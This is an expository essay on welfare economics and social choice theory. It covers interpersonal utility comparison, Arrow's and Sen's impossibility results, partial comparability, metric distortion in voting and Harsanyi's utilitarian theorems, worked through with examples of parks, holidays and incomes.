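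The water example fairly answers anyone who infers from our uncertainty that there is nothing to measure. It helps less with comparisons between people, because they have no common test like the one the home-made thermometers had. A physical basis for the mind gives us brain states to compare, but we would still need to know which state in Bob's brain matches which in Ann's, and that requires the equal conversion assumption again. Ng is also measuring happiness, which he acknowledges can differ from strength of preference. He admits that the practical difficulties are an order of magnitude greater than those of finding out how people rank their options, and for most policy purposes he would use willingness to pay instead.

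### How rough a comparison can be

Rough comparisons may be enough for some decisions. In the transfer example, Ann's gain was about nine and a half times Bob's loss. If the logarithm is roughly right, we only need to be confident that Bob is not nine and a half times as responsive to income as Ann, and the ordinary behavioural evidence that Little and Harsanyi relied on seems good enough for that.

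Suppose that Bob earns 30,000 dollars and Ann 25,000. The same transfer of 1,000 dollars raises Ann's utility by 0.039 and lowers Bob's by 0.034. If Bob is 16 per cent more responsive than Ann, total utility falls. Nobody in this debate has offered a way to detect a difference that small between two people.

Abba Lerner suggested in 1944 that ignorance might favour equality. In the earlier example with incomes of 100,000 and 10,000 dollars, suppose that one person is ten times as responsive as the other but we don't know which. The transfer lowers total utility by 0.005 if Bob is the more responsive and raises it by 0.943 if Ann is, so with even odds the expected change is a gain of about 0.47. This argument replaces the premise of equal capacity, which Edgeworth had rejected, with even odds. It still assumes that "ten times as responsive" describes something real, and Robbins's visitor,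 who is certain that his caste feels more, would not accept the odds.

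## What Arrow and Sen proved about cardinal utility without comparison

Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen proved that, under conditions many economists found reasonable, cardinal utility without comparison between people gives a council no more to work with than people's rankings do, although it seems to give much more. An economist could accept all of Robbins's objections and still believe in this kind of utility. She could hold that Ann's preference for the playground over the car park is three times as strong as her preference for the park over the playground, while refusing to compare the strength of Ann's preferences with Bob's.

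### What a rule may depend on

Suppose the council asks every resident for a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, and uses a fixed rule to turn these numbers into one social ranking. Sen called such a rule a social welfare functional. One such rule adds up the numbers for each option, and another ranks options by the lowest number anyone gives them.

The numbers contain more detail than anyone thinks is real. If Ann's unit is arbitrary, multiplying her numbers by five should not change the council's ranking. An assumption about what utility means therefore amounts to an invariance condition, a list of changes to the numbers that must not affect the social ranking. Baccelli uses the four below, where *uᵢ* is person *i*'s utility function and every *a* is positive.

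| Assumption | Changes that must not affect the social ranking | Comparisons that keep their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility, no comparison | A different increasing function for each person | Which of two options a person prefers |
| Cardinal utility, no comparison | *aᵢuᵢ* + *bᵢ*, with a separate *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* for each person | Also how large one of a person's gaps is relative to another of her own |
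| Ordinal utility with level comparability | The same increasing function for everyone | Also who is better off |
| Cardinal utility with unit comparability | *auᵢ* + *bᵢ*, with one *a* for everyone | Also who gains or loses more |

A rule can use less information when its ranking must stay the same under more changes to the utility numbers. Multiplying Ann's numbers by five while leaving Bob's alone changed the winner from the car park to the park, so the utilitarian sum fails the condition for cardinal utility without comparison. It meets the condition for unit comparability because a common *a* multiplies every difference between totals by the same amount and the *bᵢ* cancel out.

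### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could satisfy a short list of modest conditions. In Sen's framework they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever utilities people turn out to have.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
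- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- Ordinal utility without comparison, as in the table.

He proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. Arrow himself worked with rankings rather than numbers, so the last condition was already part of his set-up. Sen's version makes it a separate assumption, which an economist can replace while keeping the others.

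Majority voting fails on the first condition. Suppose Ann ranks the park first, then the playground, then the car park. Bob ranks the playground first, then the car park, then the park. A third resident, Cara, ranks the car park first, then the park, then the playground. Ann and Cara prefer the park to the playground, Ann and Bob prefer the playground to the car park, and Bob and Cara prefer the car park to the park. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majorities do not produce a ranking.

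The proof is short when there are only two people. Suppose Ann prefers the park to the playground, Bob prefers the playground to the park, and the rule ranks the park higher. Only the order of each person's two numbers can matter, so the rule must rank the park higher whenever Ann and Bob disagree in this way, whatever they think of a third option, the car park. Now let Ann's order be park, playground, car park, and Bob's be playground, car park, park. The rule ranks the park above the playground because Ann and Bob disagree on that pair as before, and it ranks the playground above the car park because both prefer it. A consistent social ranking must then put the park above the car park, even though only Ann prefers it, so her preference decides that pair too. Repeating the step with the options in other orders shows that her preference decides every pair, which makes her a dictator.

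If the rule had ranked Bob's choice higher at the start, he would have become the dictator instead. Ranking the park and the playground equal does not avoid a dictator. With the same two rankings, the park would still end up above the car park against Bob's wishes, and one more step would put the park above the playground after all, as Ann wants. With more people, the usual proof starts from the smallest group that can impose its view on some pair of options and shows that it has only one member.

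### Why cardinal utility does not help

Arrow's theorem assumes ordinal utility. Sen showed in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that the impossibility remains even if utility is cardinal, as long as it is not compared between people. Asking people how strongly they feel is therefore not enough to avoid it.

The key step is to show that, for any two options *x* and *y*, a rule that meets the conditions can use only the order. Take two sets of utilities, *u* and *v*, in which every person ranks *x* and *y* the same way, though perhaps with very different strengths. For each person, set

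*a* = (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)) / (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) and *b* = *v*(*x*) − *a*·*u*(*x*).

The two gaps have the same sign, so *a* is positive. (If a person is indifferent between *x* and *y*, both gaps are zero and any positive *a* will do.) Then *au* + *b* equals *v* at both *x* and *y*. Moving from *u* to *au* + *b* changes only each person's unit and zero, so the social ranking stays the same. Moving from *au* + *b* to *v* changes nothing at *x* or *y*, so by independence the social ranking of that pair stays the same. The social ranking of *x* and *y* is therefore the same under *u* as under *v*, which means it depends only on how each person orders the two. Arrow's theorem then applies, so the only rules left are dictatorships.

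Ann's utilities are 1 for the park, 0.75 for the playground and 0 for the car park. Suppose that she comes to dislike the playground, and her utilities become 1, 0.1 and 0. This is a real change in the strength of her preferences, since the gap between the park and the playground has grown from a quarter of her scale to nine tenths of it. But multiplying her old utilities by 3.6 and subtracting 2.6 gives 1 for the park, 0.1 for the playground and −2.6 for the car park. These numbers represent her old preferences on a different scale, and they match her new utilities for the park and the playground. The two sets of numbers differ only for the car park, and under independence the council cannot use that difference when it ranks the other two.

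Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why in general terms. A cardinal scale adds information about how one utility gap compares with another. That comparison takes at least three options, but independence allows the council to look at only two at a time. Sen concluded that cardinality alone "seems to kill no dragons".

The proof requires both the zero and the unit of a cardinal scale to be arbitrary. If utility had a natural zero and only the unit were arbitrary, we could no longer choose *b* to make the numbers match. Baccelli points out that some rules then satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions, provided that everyone's utility is positive. One such rule multiplies people's utilities together. Suppose Ann has 4 with the park and 1 with the car park, while Bob has 2 and 6. The products are 8 and 6, so the park wins, and it still wins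 if we multiply all of Bob's numbers by ten. But if we have put Bob's zero one unit too low, his true numbers are 1 and 5, the products are 4 and 5, and the car park wins. Someone like Ng, who thinks happiness has a natural zero, could use this rule as long as nobody falls below that zero, but choices among a few options do not reveal where it is.

### What a common unit or a common level allows

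If people's gains and losses are comparable but their levels of utility are not (unit comparability), the utilitarian sum satisfies every other condition on Arrow's list. As Roberts reports, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that only weighted sums satisfy those conditions. If the rule must also treat people alike, the weights are equal.

For two people, the equal-weights result has a short proof. Suppose the park gives Ann 5 and Bob 0, and the playground gives Ann 4 and Bob 1. The levels have no meaning, so we can subtract 4 from all of Ann's numbers. The park now gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, and the playground gives Ann 0 and Bob 1. The options differ only in who gets the 1, so a rule that treats people alike must rank them as equally good. The same argument works for any two options with the same total. An option with a larger total ranks higher. If the playground gave Ann 4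 and Bob 2, both would be better off than under a hypothetical option that gave them 3.5 and 1.5, which ranks equal to the park because the totals match.

The argument assumes that nothing about an option matters except the utilities it produces. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show that this follows from unrestricted domain, independence, and the condition that two options are equally good whenever everyone gets the same utility from both. Without that last condition, other facts about the options can still break ties between options with equal total utility.

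Under level comparability, we can say who is better off but not by how much. If the rule also treats people alike, it must rank options by the utility of the person in one fixed position, such as the worst-off, the median or the best-off. Adding the weak requirement that people with lower utility count for at least as much as people with higher utility leaves only maximin, which ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person. Maximin gives no credit for improving Bob's life if Ann is worse off than he is and her position stays the same. A refinement called leximin fixes this by comparing the next-worst-off people whenever the worst-off are tied.

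If the council can compare both levels and gains, it has more rules to choose from, though Roberts argues that this information is still more limited than economists tend to assume. Suppose the council judges that 10 each for Ann and Bob is exactly as good as 8 for Ann and 14 for Bob. Since the unit is arbitrary, we can halve or double everyone's distance from 10, so 10 each must also be as good as 9 and 12, or 6 and 18. The council therefore cannot treat large inequalities as more than proportionately worse than small ones. It also cannot distinguish a society where everyone is destitute from one where everyone is rich, because adding the same amount to all the numbers is an allowed change.

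### Rough comparisons

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that economists had considered only two extremes, an exact common unit of utility and none, when many everyday judgements need something in between. In his Nobel lecture, printed in the *American Economic Review* in 1999, he gave the example of Emperor Nero. We can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without believing that we could match up everyone's utilities one to one.

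Sen proposed giving each person a weight, as in the utilitarian sum, but specifying only the range in which the weights lie. Suppose that, on our best guess at a common unit, a policy would bring Ann a gain of 3 and Bob a loss of 1, and that we are confident only that the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's lies between one half and two. If we set Bob's weight at 1, the worst case for the policy is a ratio of one half, where Ann's gain is worth 1.5 and Bob's loss 1. The total rises at every ratio in the range, so we can approve the policy without knowing the exact weights. If Bob's loss were 2, the total would fall by 0.5 at a ratio of one half and rise by 4 at a ratio of two, so we would have to leave the policy and the status quo unranked.

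In general, if the ratio lies between 1/*k* and *k*, we can approve a policy when the gain is more than *k* times the loss and reject it when the loss is more than *k* times the gain. When *k* is 1, this rule ranks policies by the utilitarian sum. As *k* grows, we can resolve fewer conflicts, until we can rank only the options on which nobody's interests conflict. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) likewise describes Sen's ranking as more complete than Pareto's and less complete than the utilitarian one.

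This makes the earlier tax examples more precise. With *k* equal to 2, taking 1,000 dollars from someone on 100,000 and giving it to someone on 10,000 passes easily, because the gain is about nine and a half times the loss. We cannot settle the same transfer from someone on 30,000 to someone on 25,000, where the gain is only about 1.16 times the loss. In the car park vote, where 51 residents gained 1 each and 49 lost 10 each, the losses outweigh the gains. If nobody's weight is more than twice anyone else's, the gains are worth at most 102 when the losses are worth 490.

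Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that many public decisions need only crude interpersonal comparisons, including disaster relief, transfers from the very rich to the very poor, and quarantining a few people to protect millions. He also separates two reasons for leaving options unranked: there may be a true ratio between Ann's weight and Bob's that we do not know, or there may be no fact about the ratio beyond its range. The arithmetic is the same either way, but only someone who thinks there is a true ratio can try to narrow the range with better evidence or act on probabilities, as Lerner did.

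Partial comparability doesn't fully meet Arrow's conditions, since he required a ranking of every pair of options. The range also needs defending, since Robbins's visitor, who believes that his caste feels everything ten times as strongly, would reject a limit of two. But a limit of two is much easier to defend than an exact ratio, and the behavioural evidence that Little and Harsanyi relied on is good enough for many such limits.

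### Comparisons that come in through a third option

Sen's proof depends on independence as much as on the lack of interpersonal comparisons, so giving up independence also avoids his impossibility result. Most social choice theorists now think of allowing comparisons and giving up independence as separate ways to avoid it. On this view, Arrow and Sen were wrong to suggest in their early work that we must either compare people's welfare or accept a dictator.

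The usual example is the Borda count, under which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose three residents rank the park first, the playground second and the car park last, while two others rank the playground first, the car park second and the park last. The playground gets 7 points and the park 6. If the two others move the car park to the bottom of their rankings, the playground keeps its 7 points but the park rises to 8. The social ranking of the park and the playground has reversed, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two they prefer. The Borda count uses only rankings, has no dictator and does not compare one person's welfare with another's.

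Baccelli agrees that such rules refute the old claim if "comparison" means comparison of welfare, but he argues that a broader version holds. The number of options that Ann ranks below the playground stays the same however we rescale her utilities, and the same is true for Bob, so we can compare the two numbers without assuming a common unit. The playground is also three quarters of the way up Ann's cardinal scale in any unit, and rules with normalised sums use this information. Both comparisons need at least one option besides the pair being ranked, and independence forbids using it. Dropping independence helps because it lets the council compare people again, by ranks or by relative positions.

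To support this, he supposes that the council uses Borda points but refuses to assume that a point on Ann's ballot is worth the same as a point on Bob's. The social ranking must then stay the same however we stretch or shift each person's points. Sen's rescaling works on the points as it did on the utilities, and leaves only the order. So the Borda count escapes the theorem only because it treats a point as worth the same on every ballot.

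Baccelli's revised claim is that any rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and has no dictator must rely on comparing either people's welfare or something else about them. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond considered a similar claim in 2004 and thought it might not be very profound, since even choosing a dictator means comparing something. Baccelli answers that non-dictatorship already rules out comparing people by name alone, which leaves a real choice about which facts to compare.

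Baccelli seems right that dropping independence does not avoid interpersonal comparison. He does not show, or claim to show, that ranks or relative positions are good measures of how much people care. Anyone can count the options below the playground on two ballots, but Robbins thought nobody could answer questions like whether two places on Ann's ballot stand for as much feeling as two places on Bob's.

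### What rankings reveal once utilities are comparable

Suppose we set aside Robbins's objection and put everyone's utilities on one scale, but the council still sees only how people vote. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) asks what the council could then learn about average utility from the vote. He assumes that utilities run from 0 to 1, that everyone must vote, and that everyone votes for the policy that is better for them. The council knows how well off people are under the existing policy but not under the proposed one.

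If everyone has 0.6 now and 55 per cent vote for the proposal, those who vote for it would get between 0.6 and 1, and those who vote against it would get between 0 and 0.6. The average under the proposal is therefore between 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 and 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82. This range contains 0.6, so the council cannot tell which policy is better. Manski proves that the range includes the average under the existing policy whatever the result of the vote.

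The council still has to choose, and one standard approach is to minimise the largest possible loss from choosing wrongly. Keeping the existing policy could forgo a gain in average utility of up to 0.82 − 0.6 = 0.22, and adopting the proposal could lower average utility by up to 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27, so the council should keep the existing policy even though 55 per cent voted to replace it. In general, this approach favours the proposal when its share of the vote exceeds the current average utility. If everyone had 0.4 now, 45 per cent of the vote would be enough. Majority rule sets the threshold at one half however well off people already are, and a supermajority rule also uses a fixed threshold.

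Manski's result is useful mainly as a warning, because it requires more than unit comparability. The ends of the scale must also mean the same for everyone, and someone must have measured current utility on it. Even then, a vote between two policies cannot show which has the higher average utility.

Computer scientists have found stronger guarantees by assuming more about people's preferences. In their model, voters and options are points in a space, and the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad the option is for that voter. The distances obey the triangle inequality, so going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The council sees only each voter's ranking of the options from nearest to farthest. A rule's metric distortion is the worst possible ratio between voters' average distance to the option it picks and their average distance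 to the best option.

Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, illustrates the problem with two voters and two options. A park and a car park are a distance of 1 apart, and Ann votes for the park and Bob for the car park. If Ann lives at the park and Bob lives halfway between the two, Bob hardly minds which is chosen, and the voters' average distance is 1/4 from the park and 3/4 from the car park. If Bob lives at the car park and Ann lives halfway, the two averages are reversed. The ballots are the same in both cases, so whichever option the council picks may be three times as far from the voters, on average, as the other. Tossing a coin gives an expected average distance of 1/2, which is only twice the minimum.

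The winner of a majority vote between two options is never more than three times as far from the voters, on average, as the loser. Let *D* be the distance between the park and the car park, and suppose the car park wins. At least half of the voters are no farther from the car park than from the park, so each of them is at least *D*/2 from the park, and the average distance to the park is at least *D*/4. By the triangle inequality, each of the other voters is at most *D* farther from the car park than from the park, which adds at most *D*/2 to the average. The average distance to the car park is therefore at most three times the average distance to the park. The vote with 100 residents comes close to this limit. If the 49 live at the park and the 51 live almost halfway to the car park, the total distance is about 74.5*D* to the car park and 25.5*D* to the park.

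With more than two options, the best rules that don't use chance also achieve a distortion of 3. Rules that use chance do better. In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) found one with a distortion of at most 2.1248, close to the limit of about 2.1126 for any rule that uses only rankings. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) shows that a lottery between two options is enough to get below 3.

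These guarantees depend on a strong interpersonal comparison. In this model nobody can prefer the park to the car park by more than *D*, and *D* is the same for everyone. In Rossi's example, one person wants the best option ten times as much as someone else with the same ranking. The model allows this only if the other person is nearly indifferent. Shah notes that a shared space puts all costs on one scale, which rankings alone cannot do. Without the space, the distortion has no upper limit unless we normalise utilities. If we make each person's utilities add up to 1, the distortion of the best rule that doesn't use chance grows with the square of the number of options. For the best rule that does use chance, it grows with the square root of that number.

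*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies ballots on which voters can also mark a step in their ranking as a strong preference. A vegetarian choosing between pizza, a burger and a steak could mark the step from pizza to the burger. In the paper's model, a preference is strong if the distance to the nearer option is at most a fixed fraction of the distance to the farther one. If voters mark every step that meets this definition and no others, one of the paper's voting rules achieves a distortion well below 3, provided that every voter's first strong preference comes near the top of the ballot. With four options and a fraction of one half, the worst-case loss from ignoring the marks is at least a factor of two. But if voters may leave a strong preference unmarked, the best guarantee goes back to 3, because they might all submit plain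 rankings.

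## Cardinal utility from choices between gambles

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure the gaps between one person's preferences using only her ranking of gambles. Even economists who distrusted introspection could accept this ranking as evidence.

Suppose Ann prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains, and a week in the mountains to a week at home. We offer her either the mountains for certain or a lottery that sends her to the sea with some probability and otherwise leaves her at home. She takes the lottery if the chance of the sea is 0.99 and the mountains if it is 0.01, and at some probability in between she is indifferent. If that probability is 0.7, we give the sea a utility of 1, home 0 and the mountains 0.7. If it were 0.1, she would risk losing the mountains for a slim chance of the sea, so the mountains would be only a little better for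 her than home.

The scale extends to outcomes better than the sea or worse than home. If Ann is indifferent between the sea for certain and a gamble with a 0.25 chance of a trip round the world and a 0.75 chance of home, the trip has a utility of 4.

Ann is indifferent between the mountains and a 0.7 chance of the sea. Suppose she is also indifferent between a week in a city and a 0.4 chance of the sea, so the mountains have a utility of 0.7 and the city has a utility of 0.4. If a coin toss decides which of the two she gets, we can replace each prize with its equivalent chance of the sea. The toss then becomes a 0.55 chance of the sea, so its utility is 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. The utility of any gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which economists call expected utility.

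### What the method assumes and what it leaves open

The method works if Ann's ranking of gambles obeys four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes one gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Independence: if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when we mix the same chance of a third gamble into both.
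- Continuity: if she prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to home, some lottery between the sea and home is better than the mountains, and some other lottery between them is worse.

She must also care only about the overall probability of each final prize, so she values a lottery whose prizes are lottery tickets the same as a single lottery with the same chances. The independence axiom is unrelated to Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. John Harsanyi, whose arguments take up most of what follows, knew that people sometimes break these axioms, for instance because they enjoy danger. In such cases he would have used the preferences people would hold under ideal conditions.

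A person's choices between gambles can distinguish between utility functions that her purchases cannot, such as ln *m*, *m* and *m*² for an income of *m*. Suppose she has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 100,000 dollars. The smallest certain income she would accept instead is about 31,600 dollars if her utility function is ln *m*, 55,000 if it is *m*, and about 71,100 if it is *m*².

As with any cardinal scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If Bob is also indifferent at 0.7, his scale looks just like Ann's, but that does not show that he wants the sea as much as she does. Harsanyi tried two ways to get from these separate scales to a sum of utilities across people.

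### An observer who might be anyone

In 1953 Harsanyi argued that a moral judgement about society is the preference someone would have if she did not know which position in it she would occupy. Choosing between societies would then mean choosing between gambles. If she gives herself an equal chance of being each member and obeys the axioms, she ranks societies by the average of her utilities for the positions in them. With a fixed population, this is the same as ranking them by the total.

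The economist William Vickrey had made a similar suggestion in 1945, and his version is easier to calculate with. Suppose someone is about to join a society in which half the people earn 10,000 dollars and half earn 100,000, and her utility function is ln *m*. By the figures above, her caution about her own income would make her dislike this inequality and prefer any society in which everyone earned more than about 31,600 dollars, although the average income in the unequal one is 55,000.

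Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, separates two steps in Harsanyi's defence of equal chances. The first goes from impartiality to ignorance of one's position, and the second from ignorance to equal probabilities. Neither follows logically, and philosophers have long criticised the principle behind the second, that someone who knows nothing about several possibilities should treat them as equally likely. John Rawls thought that people choosing in such ignorance should not use probabilities at all, and argued that they would follow maximin.

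Vickrey's observer uses her own tastes throughout, and Mongin doubts that this is impartial enough for a moral judgement. From 1955 Harsanyi required the observer to imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so when she imagines being Ann, she must rank gambles as Ann does.

Suppose that, on the observer's own scale, being Ann by the sea is worth 0.9 and being Ann at home 0.3. Being Ann in the mountains must then be seven tenths of the way from 0.3 to 0.9, which is 0.72. Suppose also that being Bob by the sea is worth 0.7 and being Bob at home 0.5. Ann's scale covers 0.6 of the observer's scale and Bob's covers 0.2, so Ann's preferences have three times the weight of Bob's in the observer's average. But we can't tell from Ann's or Bob's choices between gambles whether 0.6 and 0.2 are the right figures.

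### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 argument does without the imaginary observer. Its modern form has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms.
2. The social ranking of gambles obeys them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, the social ranking puts it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, the social ranking puts it higher.

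It follows that the social ranking orders gambles by the expected value of *W* = Σ *aᵢuᵢ*, where *uᵢ* is person *i*'s gamble utility and *aᵢ* is a positive weight. Harsanyi's original third premise, from 1955, was weaker. It required only that two gambles be equally good socially if they are equally good for everyone, which allows weights that are not positive. He suggested a stronger version in a footnote and used the version above in 1992.

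In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive the additive form for two people using little more than the rules of probability. Their derivation is easy to follow with an example about holidays. Suppose an employer gives Ann and Bob a week off each. Both like the sea best and home least. The mountains have a utility of 0.7 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob. On the social scale, sending both to the sea is worth 1 and leaving both at home is worth 0. Let *w* be the social value of sending only Ann to the sea, and *v* the value of sending only Bob.

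Ann is indifferent between going to the mountains and a 0.7 chance of the sea. If Bob stays at home either way, the two options are equally good socially by the third premise, so sending only Ann to the mountains is worth 0.7*w*. By the same reasoning, sending only Bob there is worth 0.4*v*.

A coin toss could decide who goes to the mountains in two ways. In the first, heads sends both Ann and Bob and tails leaves both at home. In the second, heads sends only Ann and tails sends only Bob. Each has an even chance of going either way, so neither prefers one toss to the other, and by the third premise the two are equally good. If *x* is the value of sending both to the mountains, the first toss has value ½*x* and the second ½(0.7*w*) + ½(0.4*v*). Therefore *x* = 0.7*w* + 0.4*v*, a weighted sum of their utilities. The same argument with the sea in place of the mountains gives *w* + *v* = 1.

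The proof assumes that every combination of holidays is possible, an assumption Harsanyi did not state until 1992. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality for its own sake also have a principled reason to reject the third premise. One of the two coins always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while the other always leaves one of them better off, so people who value equality may prefer the first coin even though neither Ann nor Bob does.

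### Weights that the theorem does not supply

The proof does not determine *w*. Suppose the employer can afford only one holiday and must choose between the mountains for Ann, worth 0.7*w*, and the sea for Bob, worth 1 − *w*. If *w* is 0.5, the values are 0.35 and 0.5, and Bob should go. If *w* is 0.6, they are 0.42 and 0.4, and Ann should go. Both rankings satisfy all three premises.

Multiplying Ann's utilities by *w* and Bob's by *v* turns the formula into a plain sum, but this only moves the weights into the units. Greaves therefore accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, although Harsanyi often wrote as if he had established the ordinary form.

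This result is consistent with Sen's proof that, under Arrow's other conditions, cardinal utility without interpersonal comparison allows only dictatorships. Sen required one rule that works whatever utilities people have and gives the same ranking when someone's unit changes. Harsanyi started with one fixed set of preferences and one social ranking, so if we rescale Ann's utilities, we can keep that ranking by changing her weight.

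Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves interpersonal comparisons. John Broome held that it presupposes them, and Richard Jeffrey held that we can derive them from it. Harsanyi took a middle view, that anyone who accepts the premises must act as if she compared people's utilities, just as a rational person who bets must act as if she assigned probabilities, even when the evidence does not settle what they are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him that the theorem neither presupposes comparisons nor implies them. On their reading, the sum adds numbers on the social scale, not Ann's good to Bob's, which might make no more sense than adding a length to a mass. This seems right, and it means that the theorem cannot answer Robbins. The theorem shows that a consistent social ranking contains some rate of exchange between Ann and Bob, but Robbins's complaint was that nobody has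 evidence for one rate over another.

### Gamble utility and welfare

Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, made a separate objection that would stand even if we knew the weights. Suppose welfare is comparable between people, and each person chooses between gambles by the expected square root of their welfare. They would exchange an even chance of 100 or 0 units of welfare for 25 units for certain, because the square root of 25 is 5, halfway between 0 and 10.

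| | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Sum of welfare | Sum of gamble utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcome | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Equal outcome | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian who adds welfare must choose the unequal outcome, but a social ranking that adds gamble utilities places the equal one higher and still satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. This ranking is a version of prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off. So even if *W* is a sum of gamble utilities, utilitarianism does not follow without a further argument that gamble utility increases linearly with welfare.

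Because of the same gap, choices between gambles can mismeasure preference intensity. Suppose Ann and Bob both get 100 units of welfare from the park, 36 from the playground and 0 from the car park. When choosing between gambles, Ann maximizes the expected square root of her welfare, while Bob is neutral about risk and maximizes expected welfare. With the park at 1 and the car park at 0, the playground has a utility of 0.6 for Ann and 0.36 for Bob. A council that took these numbers for strengths of preference would conclude that Ann gains much more than Bob when a playground replaces the car park, although both gain 36 units of welfare. The utilities differ only because Ann dislikes risk more.

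Harsanyi replied that if Sen accepted the axioms for social choices, Sen would in practice choose policies by adding gamble utilities, and would merely refuse to call them welfare. Harsanyi called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves points out that this does not address Sen's point that another quantity may deserve the name of welfare.

Greaves defends Harsanyi anyway, because there may have been no such definite quantity. Suppose two people are moving cubic boxes and one asks whether a box "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. They agree on which box is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. Greaves suggests that the word "well-being" was similarly imprecise before the 1940s. People could say that one life was better than another, but their use of the word did not settle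 whether one difference in well-being was twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was free to make the word precise by defining it in terms of gambles, and under that definition weighted utilitarianism follows from his premises. On this view, the 100 and 36 in the table have no meaning until someone says how they were measured.

Greaves's defence allows that there are other ways to fix the sizes of the gaps. It would fail only if "well-being" had already meant one of those scales rather than the one from gambles. She finds few alternatives. One is to count the steps between two states of happiness, as Ng does with his smallest noticeable increases in pleasure, and another is to use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also list the ranking of exchanges, which needs no theory of happiness. Suppes and Winet's choice between two trades ranks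 improvements in this way without any risk. Enough consistent rankings of this kind yield a cardinal scale, which need not match the one from gambles. This does not refute Greaves, since "well-being" may have been indeterminate between the two scales. But a ranking of exchanges is very close to what "strength of preference" ordinarily means, so if gambles are meant to measure that, Sen's objection has definite content.

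One could also argue directly that gamble utility increases linearly with welfare. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, on which one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. It implies that a person should be indifferent between keeping her welfare as it is and tossing a coin to double it or lose it all, which Broome thinks implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer an indirect defence. If two outcomes are equally good whenever they differ only in who has which level of welfare, Harsanyi's theorem implies that everyone must have the same attitude to risks in welfare. Risk neutrality then seems the natural choice, because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. But they admit that it is incredible that everyone must share one attitude to risk, and a critic could equally take this as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

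Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, takes Sen's side, and in the 2026 version of the paper he tries to provide the rival measure that Sen's side had lacked. He treats gamble utility as the product of both a person's welfare and her attitude to risks in welfare. If Ann's utility rises more and more slowly with her wealth, this may be because each extra dollar adds less to her welfare, because she is cautious about risks in welfare, or both. To separate the two, Dietrich assumes that her attitude to these risks does not change as she becomes better off. For example, if an even chance of 1 or 2 units of welfare is as good for her as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. With some further assumptions, he can recover a measure of welfare from her ranking of gambles, and it usually differs from gamble utility.

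This weakens Harsanyi's claim that gambles give us only one scale, but the new scale depends on its assumptions. The main one is that adding the same amount of welfare to every outcome of a gamble raises the gamble's value by that amount. People whose choices maximize the expected square root of welfare violate it. They value an even chance of 0 or 100 at 25, but an even chance of 100 or 200 at about 146 instead of 125. Dietrich also objects that a society which simply adds up welfare is neutral about risks in welfare even if all its members are cautious. He proposes that society adopt its members' average attitude to these risks.

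### Whose preferences decide between being Ann and being Bob

The observer gave Ann's scale a range of 0.6 and Bob's a range of 0.2. The observer based these ranges on her extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Harsanyi's similarity argument implied that everyone with enough information would form the same extended preferences. Mongin finds that nothing in Harsanyi's framework justifies this. Without that agreement, each observer has her own utilitarian formula.

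Suppose a second observer gives Ann's scale a range of 0.2 and Bob's 0.6. The employer must again choose between the mountains for Ann and the sea for Bob. The first observer compares 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for Ann with 0.2 for Bob and would send Ann. The second compares 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for Ann with 0.6 for Bob and would send Bob. Both are impartial in Harsanyi's sense, since each gives herself an even chance of being either person, and both respect Ann's and Bob's own rankings.

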